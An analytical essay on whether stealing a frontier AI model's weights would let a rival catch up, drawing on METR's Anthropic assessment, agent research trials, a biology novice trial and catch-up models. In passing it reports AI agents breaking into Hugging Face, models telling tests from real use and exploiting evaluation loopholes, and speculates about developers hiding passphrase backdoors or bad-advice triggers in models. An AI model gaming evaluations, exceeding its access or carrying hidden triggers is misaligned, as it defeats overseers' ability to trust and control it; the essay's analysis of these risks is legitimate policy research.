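4. Nothing else holds the thief back, such as a shortage of chips or the need for laboratory work.

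If all four are true, even a thief with no AI industry could build a better model than the one he stole. Each can also be partly true. For example, a system might be able to fine-tune a model but not plan a large pretraining run, so stealing it would help the thief only with fine-tuning.

The first and third premises tend to conflict. A government with no AI industry lacks so much expertise that almost any advanced model could offer its engineers new information, but they would struggle to notice when the model is wrong. A leading Chinese company could judge the advice much better but needs it less. It mostly lacks the last few improvements that put the American companies ahead, which are what a model is least likely to contain information about.

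### What AI systems contribute to AI research

The companies that build the leading models report that those models now do a substantial part of AI research and development. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contribution. Also that month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

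Anthropic has since gone further in its filings for a planned sale of shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. On 2 November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research, and on 10 November it said it had met it. Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace at which models improve. The company says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to the first condition. It based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones.

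The fullest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal test scores, training data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger thezvi quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones). METR's best guess, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI.

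There is some dispute about when Anthropic crossed its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it had already done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

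How the acceleration comes about matters more to a thief than its date. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting people, and less by working alone. A doubling achieved this way is strong evidence that the system is very useful to some of the world's best AI researchers, but much weaker evidence that it could replace them. In economists' terms, the system may be a complement to expertise, which makes experts more productive, or a substitute for it. A thief without experts would gain a great deal from a substitute but rather little from a complement.

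### Two research questions without an expert in charge

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when nobody with expertise directs the work. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that works with tables could detect that new data differed from the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate allowance for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

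The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and needed people only for logistics, such as fixing a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents began with hypotheses much like the ones the human researchers first tried, but gave up the most ambitious ones after inconclusive tests on data sets that were too small or artificial. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in nearly all the same ways.

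Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues also caution that nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind. Much of that development may consist of improving a known measure, such as the speed of a training run. Agents have beaten skilled people at several tasks like that.

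The first premise therefore looks largely true of engineering, which covers most of what a thief needs to run a stolen model for many users and much of what he needs to train another. The premise looks doubtful for research judgement, the ability to choose what to try and to recognise when an approach has failed.

### The developer's unpublished recipe

Even a stolen AI system with excellent judgement might not know how its developer trained it. It could have learned general skills, such as diagnosing an unstable training run, from published papers, code and practice, but the developer's mix of data, training settings and record of what didn't work are mostly secret. Unless the developer had trained the system on internal documents, asking it for these details would produce at best an informed guess.

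Anthropic's treatment of the METR assessment suggests that the recipe is still valuable. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, wrote that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Rivals can already question Anthropic's released models, so removing the information would have achieved little if those models could supply it. This evidence is only suggestive, because McCandlish also mentioned commercial reasons and a released model may withhold things that a stolen one would reveal.

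A thief could instead ask the system to rediscover the recipe. The thief would have an advantage over the original researchers, who did not know that a model of this quality was possible and had none to examine. But rediscovery would require experiments, which need chips to run. The system might also find a different recipe that worked as well, which would be enough for a thief who only wanted a better model.

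In Banerjee's example, a rival steals an unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times as fast. The rival could then speed up its own research by the same factor and overtake the leader. Rodriguez reports that METR's data on Anthropic included three internal models better than any the public has seen, so the kind of model Banerjee has in mind exists. But the fivefold speedup would depend on the developer's whole organisation. Agents inside a developer can presumably read its code, notes and earlier experimental results, and they work for people who know which problems matter. A stolen copy would come without those people, and without the documents unless the rival took them too, so the rival should expect a smaller speedup, at least at first.

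### Whether the system would do what the thief wants

Refusals are probably the smallest obstacle to getting expertise from a stolen model, even though developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A thief who asks how to write training code or why a run has failed is asking what ordinary customers ask, and will get the same answers.

Unreliable work is a bigger problem. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be, and the agents drifted away from all of them. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers unread for exceeding its nine-page limit. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of AI systems "jagged" because the leading systems excel at some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones. They also struggle to recover from basic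 errors in long pieces of work. An experienced supervisor learns where a system tends to fail and checks those places. A thief without such a supervisor might discover a mistake only after it had wasted weeks of chip time.

The system might also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims other than its users'. Developers work hard to prevent this but don't always succeed, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic told investors that it did not currently expect to be able to have Claude safely design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process. A thief would have less reason for confidence than Anthropic, because he wouldn't have its records of how the model behaved during training or, presumably, its monitoring tools.

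A thief could test the model before relying on it, but Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in his tests would not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. The developer might also have prepared for a theft. Banerjee imagines a model with a hidden response to a secret passphrase, which would let the developer recognise a stolen copy. In principle, a developer could hide something more harmful in the same way, such as a tendency to give bad advice in certain circumstances. This is speculation, but a careful thief would have to consider it.

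He might still use the system. A government that believes it is losing a race may accept risks that a company with shareholders and regulators would not. The second premise is therefore probably true for ordinary engineering tasks that take hours, but even the developers don't yet rely on the system for long, unsupervised projects.

### Telling good advice from bad

Cohen and Levinthal argued that recognising the value of outside knowledge requires related knowledge. This applies to advisers as much as to documents. When A. Q. Khan brought his expertise to Pakistan, for example, almost nobody there was in a position to overrule his choice of centrifuge.

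Small errors add up when nobody catches them. In a hypothetical example, a training run depends on ten decisions that must all be right, and the system gives the right advice on each one 90% of the time. A novice who follows all the advice has a 35% chance of success. An engineer who notices and corrects four out of five mistakes has an 82% chance using the same system.

The engineer's advantage nearly disappears if each decision has a quick and reliable test. The novice can then try the advice and ask again if it fails, without having to judge it himself. Much AI research has tests like this, such as whether a program runs or whether a change improves a score. METR's estimate of a doubled pace also refers to well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure.

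However, somebody still has to choose the score and close its loopholes. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Choices that matter only in a full-scale training run cannot be tested quickly.

A thief might ask a second copy of the system to check the first one's work. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did something similar when they sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal flaws, such as hand-picked data, alongside many trivial ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several outside reviewing tools. A novice who read these reviews would have learned that the papers were weak, but not which problem to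 fix first. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

The third premise could be false at first and become true later. A system that answers any question at any hour could teach the thief's engineers well, and they would also learn from their own failed runs. Competent software engineers might become passable AI engineers fairly soon, much as the students who knew Pascal found LISP easier to learn. The thief would then still need absorptive capacity, but could build it in less time.

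### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best direct evidence on whether AI advice can replace training comes from biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, so those filters can't explain the results.

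Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. But with only nine successes in all, the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The group with AI also tended to get further through each task and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none.

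Several details fit Cohen and Levinthal's account. One task required participants to work out which materials they needed, and the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with AI made their first requests sooner but did not ask for the right materials more often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or to think of the next question. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, as one would expect if some of the skill is easier to learn from a demonstration than from words.

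However, 55% of the people who had only the internet managed to grow cells, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Biologists traditionally learn this from a mentor, partly because they have to judge the health of cells by eye. Some skills thought to be tacit are evidently easier to learn alone than experts believe.

The trial shows that models which scored very well on biology tests in mid-2025 were a poor substitute for laboratory training. It is weaker evidence about a system stolen at the end of 2026, because the models are more than a year old, the participants had only four hours of instruction in using them, and a government could choose people with more relevant backgrounds. The participants also had to carry out every step by hand. An agent doing AI research can write and run the program itself, so there would be little need to turn written advice into physical skill, which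 was one of the two main obstacles in the trial. The other obstacle, that novices can't tell when the system is wrong, would remain until the system was right nearly all the time or could find its own mistakes.

### Adviser, supervised worker and autonomous researcher

How much the thief's own staff must know depends on the role in which he can use the system.

| Role of the system | Who does the work | What the thief's staff must know |
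|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The staff | What to ask, whether the answer is right and how to carry it out |
| Supervised worker | Mostly the system | Which tasks to set, how to spot mistakes and what to try next |
| Autonomous researcher | The system | How to tell whether it is still doing what they want |

A stolen system adds little, as an adviser, to what a thief could get without stealing. Anyone can download a strong open-weight model and ask it how to train another, and many people can pay to ask a better one. The thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and those alternatives, which could be large if the stolen model were unreleased. But Hong and colleagues' results suggest that the quality of the advice was only one of the things that limited novices.

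Evidence from 2026 shows the best systems working under human supervision. At Anthropic, Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, so human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that when one part of a process becomes much faster, the unchanged parts determine how long the whole takes. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more.

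A stolen AI system that supplied some of the missing expertise would let a thief manage with far fewer experts. A rich government might be able to recruit 100 good people even if it could never find 10,000. But those 100 would have to be very good, because they would make all the decisions that the system couldn't.

A hypothetical example shows how slowly the need for experience declines. Suppose a project takes the leader's team 100 days without AI and the thief's less experienced team 300. Both teams then give part of the work to the same AI system, which does that part ten times as fast as the leader's team would have. The teams have equal numbers of chips, and each does the remaining work at its old speed.

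| Share of the work the system does | Leader | Thief | Thief's time as a multiple of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 300 days | 3.0 |
| 50% | 55 days | 155 days | 2.8 |
| 80% | 28 days | 68 days | 2.4 |
| 95% | 14.5 days | 24.5 days | 1.7 |
| All | 10 days | 10 days | 1.0 |

With the system doing 80% of the work, the thief finishes in less time than the leader needed without it. If he has only one project, such as adapting the model to a particular military use, that may be enough. But the leader has the same system and still works 2.4 times as fast, so over a long series of projects the thief's inexperience would keep putting him further behind, unless the system left almost nothing for people to do.

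Users of a stolen system would no longer need prior know-how once it could choose promising questions, recognise its failures and start again without a knowledgeable person to prompt it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments lacked these abilities, and a model would need them to replace all of Anthropic's researchers. Models may gain them soon. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would play a larger part at Anthropic before long. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's own figures, quoted by Thezvi, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But the published data for that trend cover only a few months, and the last decisions left to people may well be the hardest to automate.

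Even then, the fourth premise would have to hold. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident of this. But Anthropic has a very large supply of chips, and most thieves would have far fewer. Work outside computing has further requirements. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, but a government building a weapon would have to obtain its own, however good its AI system was.

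The system may also be harder to steal by the time it can replace experts. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic planned to take specific steps against theft before reaching its threshold for accelerated research.

A thief who relied on an autonomous researcher would still need a way to tell whether it was succeeding, failing or working towards something else. Beria could ask a physicist whether the first Soviet nuclear test looked right, but a government with no AI experts would have to ask the system itself how its work was going.

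## How long a theft would shorten an AI lead

A theft copies the leader's technology as it stood on one date, and the leader keeps improving. Even a thief with enough chips and expertise to use a stolen AI system will start out behind, by the age of the version when it was stolen plus the time it took to put it to use. How long the theft helps after that depends on how fast each side improves.

### Why the benefit fades

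In the Nelson-Phelps model, a follower that closes a fraction F of the gap each year settles at F/(F + r) of a frontier that grows at a rate r. A theft lifts the follower's technology without changing F or r, so the follower drifts back towards its old share. The extra share it gained halves every

ln 2 ÷ (F + r) years.

If F is 10% and r is 5%, a follower would lose half of the benefit of a theft in 4.6 years. A follower that had settled at 67% of the frontier and reached 100% through theft would fall to 83% after 4.6 years and 75% after 9.2. If both rates were ten times as high, which may be closer to the pace of AI, the follower would still settle at 67%, but it would lose half of the benefit in five and a half months.

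A high catch-up rate also makes the benefit of a theft fade sooner. A follower that learns quickly was already close to the leader, so its initial gain is smaller and it soon returns to where it would have been without the theft. The benefit would last only if the theft also raised F, as the theft of an AI system might.

### How far behind the followers are

The American lead in AI is shorter than the leads in bombers and mainframes were. Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours puts the lag in late 2026 at six and a half months. The gap is smaller for open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months,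 or eight points on its Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined measure of how capable a model is.

Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, eight points would take almost seven months, not four. The eight-point and four-month figures for open-weight models can both be right if the frontier recently moved faster than its trend, or moved in large steps.

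Because the leader's scores rise in steps, every estimate of the lag is somewhat arbitrary. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that a follower's new model rarely matches the score of any of the leader's models exactly, so an analyst has to compare it with the leader's next higher-scoring model, the next lower-scoring one, or a line fitted through them all. Suppose the leader released a model scoring 150 in January and another scoring 160 in September, and the follower reaches 155 in December. The follower is 11 months behind the first model and three months behind the second. A straight line between the two passes 155 in May, which makes the lag seven months.

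With a lag this short, a theft may not help a strong follower at all. If a leading Chinese company stole a four-month-old model and took two months to deploy it at scale, it would be six months behind, about where it was before. It would gain more by stealing a model that the developer had just finished and not yet released. Published estimates of the lag compare models that outsiders can test, so they don't show how far a follower is behind the leader's newest internal model.

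### Whether one theft could erase the lead

Some American politicians expect a theft to do far more damage. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper in French translation, describes letters that Ro Khanna sent to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the autumn of 2026. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead with a single click by stealing an advanced model's weights. He asked the companies to report every known attempt to obtain their weights illegally and to explain how they protect them.

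A good argument for this view is that the weights contain much of what the leader has paid for, including the benefit of experiments that never became products. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. A thief who took the finished model would not have to pay for either. One who already ran large models and took the leader's newest one could almost catch up within weeks.

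After the theft, the thief would match the leader only in the models it could run. To keep up, it would have to do its own experiments for the next model, with fewer chips. Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year on Epoch's index, slightly more than the recent trend, and the thief gains 10. The thief's rate is an assumption, since nobody has observed a company in this position. If the theft closed the gap completely, the leader would be five points ahead again after a year, which is four months of progress at the leader's rate.

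The assumption matters because Chinese companies haven't been falling behind at that rate. Their lag has stayed within a range for years, so on average they must have been improving about as fast as the American companies. The question is whether they could do so without somebody ahead to learn from.

### A follower that learns from the leader

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models exactly this kind of follower. His subject is an agreement between two countries to pause the development of advanced AI, but the part about the follower also applies to theft. The follower advances in two ways:

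follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

The second term, diffusion, is knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. It closes a fixed share, δ (delta), of the gap each month. The follower's own research grows with its compute and the quality of its models.

In Gan's main case, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, which closes 10.6% of the gap each month. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, not six, because it would have less to learn from the leader as the gap narrowed and would have to cover the last stretch mostly by itself.

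The model doesn't include a theft, but setting the gap to zero can represent one. Diffusion then stops, and the thief has only his own research, which in Gan's main case runs at 13% of the leader's pace when the two have equally good models. So the thief would fall behind quickly at first, then more slowly as the gap reopened and he could learn from the leader again.

A simpler version of the model, in which both sides' own speeds are constant, is easier to apply to Epoch's index. A follower six months behind a leader that gains 15 points a year has a gap of 7.5 points. If the follower would take 12 months to catch the leader after the leader halted, about 80% of the follower's progress, or 12 points a year, must come from diffusion, and the other three points from its own research. The table shows what would happen after a theft that closed the gap, and compares it with the earlier example.

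| Time since the theft | Thief gains a fixed 10 points a year | Thief gains 3 points a year, plus diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month behind | 2.0 months behind |
| 6 months | 2 months behind | 3.3 months behind |
| 1 year | 4 months behind | 4.8 months behind |
| 2 years | 8 months behind | 5.8 months behind |

In the right-hand column, the thief is almost back to six months behind after two years, which is where he would have been without the theft. In the middle column he ends up further behind, but the theft helped him more, because after two years he is 10 points behind instead of 17.5. A widening gap therefore doesn't show that a thief has lost the benefit of what he took, since the gap might have been even wider without the theft.

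### What drives these results

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. It uses a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both judgements taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimate that 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion is calculated from those two numbers, and nobody has measured it. In the version with constant speeds, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%.

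Published estimates of computing power suggest that Gan's main case makes the follower's own research too slow. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower whose own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace is as fast as the leader would be with 1.7% of its compute. Estimates of China's AI computing power range from about a sixteenth of America's to about a seventh. By the square-root rule, China's research would run at 25–38% of the American pace, or four to six points a year on Epoch's index. The assumed 10 points a year would require 44% of the leader's compute, so that figure looks high for a thief who gets nothing more from the leader.

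Some evidence suggests that diffusion matters a great deal. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that China's shortage of computing power alone should put it about 13 months behind, twice the actual lag. The Institute for Progress attributes much of the difference to distillation, which it thinks closes roughly half the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. Talented engineers and published research could also explain part of the difference, so distillation's contribution is uncertain. But distillation and published research would be less useful to a thief who had just caught up.

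Gan also simplifies by holding δ fixed. A leader that discovered a theft would probably tighten its security and publish less, which would lower δ just when the thief began to need diffusion again. In Gan's model, the time to catch a halted leader rises from 12 months to almost 15 if diffusion is halved, and to 13.5 if the follower's own research speed is cut by a quarter.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

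*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the best-known story of such a theft. In mid-2026, DeepCent, an invented Chinese company, is about six months behind its American rival, OpenBrain. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, an unreleased system that can triple the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. By August DeepCent has tested the stolen system, put it to use and trained it further, and is only two months behind.

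DeepCent is nevertheless losing ground, moving at half OpenBrain's pace mainly because it has less compute. China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, almost all of it used by DeepCent, while OpenBrain alone has 20%. OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to build Agent-3 within about a month of the theft and has Agent-4 by September. Chinese officials expect the gap to widen.

In this scenario, China's lag behind the United States falls from six months to two, but the capability gap grows. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI systems make its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as people could manage alone, so a six-month lead equals nine months of ordinary research. By June 2027, the algorithms improve ten times as fast, and a two-month lead equals at least 20 months of ordinary research.

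Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails. Its spies regularly obtain American algorithms, but it can make little use of them because it has no notable AI project of its own. Here the scenario assumes much the same thing as Cohen and Levinthal.

AI 2027 is an informed guess, not evidence of what a theft would do. It describes its forecasts after 2026 as much less certain than the earlier ones, and says progress could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. DeepCent also gets more than the weights, because a spy tells it about the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. But the scenario combines Khanna's fear with the usual reply to it, since the theft removes most of the lead in months, and then compute and continuing research begin to restore it.

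### When AI research feeds on itself

Agent-2 was worth stealing mainly because it sped up research. If AI systems speed up research enough, stealing one could help the thief make faster progress afterward, in addition to narrowing the gap at the time of the theft.

Better AI speeds up research on algorithms, which in turn improves AI. But discoveries also become harder to make, so this feedback loop can fade out. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs if each extra point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

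This threshold rests on two estimates. First, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to effort is about one for one. Second, the index rises by about 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score actually increases engineers' productivity by 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude's score had risen by about 16 points since the company launched its coding agent, which works out to 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also think the effect of each point is growing. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but this doesn't settle the matter,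 because progress can also speed up when a company buys more chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction, and adds that a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible.

If each point raised research productivity by 9%, a thief who closed an eight-point gap would double his productivity. At 15% a point, he would triple it. Both gains are probably overestimates, particularly if his engineers already paid for access to the leader's released models. The leader would have the same help from the model and more chips, so the thief still might not keep up.

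With faster progress, the same delay would also leave a thief further behind. A thief two months behind a leader that gains 15 points a year trails by 2.5 points. If the leader's pace rises to 60 points a year, the same delay leaves the thief 10 points behind, more than the recent gap between open-weight and closed models. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in capability and power.

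Whether the thief could follow the leader into such an acceleration depends largely on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improvements in algorithms have mostly helped very large training runs. In their extreme example, capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is lower. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute, the thief has two, and the quality of everyone's algorithms rises from two to 10. The leader's capability rises from 20 to 100, while the thief's stays at four because he has too little compute to benefit. He could still run a stolen model that was far better than anything he could train, but he could get a better one only by stealing again.

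### One theft or continuing access

A thief who can steal repeatedly doesn't need to match the leader's pace to stay close behind. Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year and the thief gains 10, and every six months the thief puts into use a stolen model that is two months old. The thief's lag would grow from two months to four before each new copy brought it back to two. With only one theft, the lag would keep growing by four months a year.

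In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leaders think they may have only one chance to steal a model, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and improve its security. They must either take the current model or wait for a better one and risk being shut out. The more AI speeds up research, the stronger the case for waiting, since a later system would speed up the thief's research more. The lack of a major theft so far is therefore weak evidence of how attractive the next generation of models will be to thieves.

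Distillation already gives followers a weaker form of repeated access. 80,000 Hours reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. In November 2026, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, cutting off this access might widen the lead by more than a single theft of weights would narrow it. But the public evidence is too limited to confirm the report's conclusion.

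Knowledge can also flow back to the leader. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, and an American company can study an improvement that a thief has made and released. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share their improvements, the field as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation could do so alone. A secret theft would add much less to this effect if the thief published nothing afterwards.

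### Whether a lead lasts long enough to be decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build superhuman AI would be far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The answer depends largely on how long the jump to superhuman AI takes compared with the leader's head start. If the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader will finish a three-week jump before the rival starts, but if the jump takes ten years, both will be working through it for most of that time.

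A theft reduces the leader's lead over the thief, but it prevents a decisive lead only if the age of the stolen version plus the time taken to exploit it is less than the lead that would be decisive. Suppose a six-month lead would be decisive, and the theft leaves the thief three months behind. If the leader then gains 15 points a year and the thief 10, the lag grows by four months a year and reaches six months after nine months. The thief has those nine months to steal again, get more chips or prepare his defences.

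Nobody knows how long a decisive lead would have to be. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has said that "every month counts" when discussing an American lead of six to nine months. In *AI 2027*, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent defenceless. But the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A lead is decisive only if the leader is able and willing to do something lasting with it.

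Gan's model takes the length of a decisive lead as an input. In his main case, both countries agree to pause for 36 months, but the follower secretly continues and overtakes the leader during the pause. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is too slow to keep it ahead. The follower's temporary lead therefore matters only if it can use that lead before losing it.

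A theft just before such a pause would be especially valuable, because it would cut the time the follower needs to catch the halted leader from 12 months to the exploitation time. Anything the follower discovered after that would put it ahead. In Gan's model, the less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring the agreement needs. If two countries had equally good models and merely moving ahead were enough to win, neither would have time to respond, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

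A thief who copies the leader's AI system may be the first to use it, although outside a pause he can't overtake the leader by copying alone. A developer might spend three months testing a new system before letting anyone use it for hacking or military planning. A thief who stole the system at the start of those three months and had it running a month later could use it for two months before its owner did.
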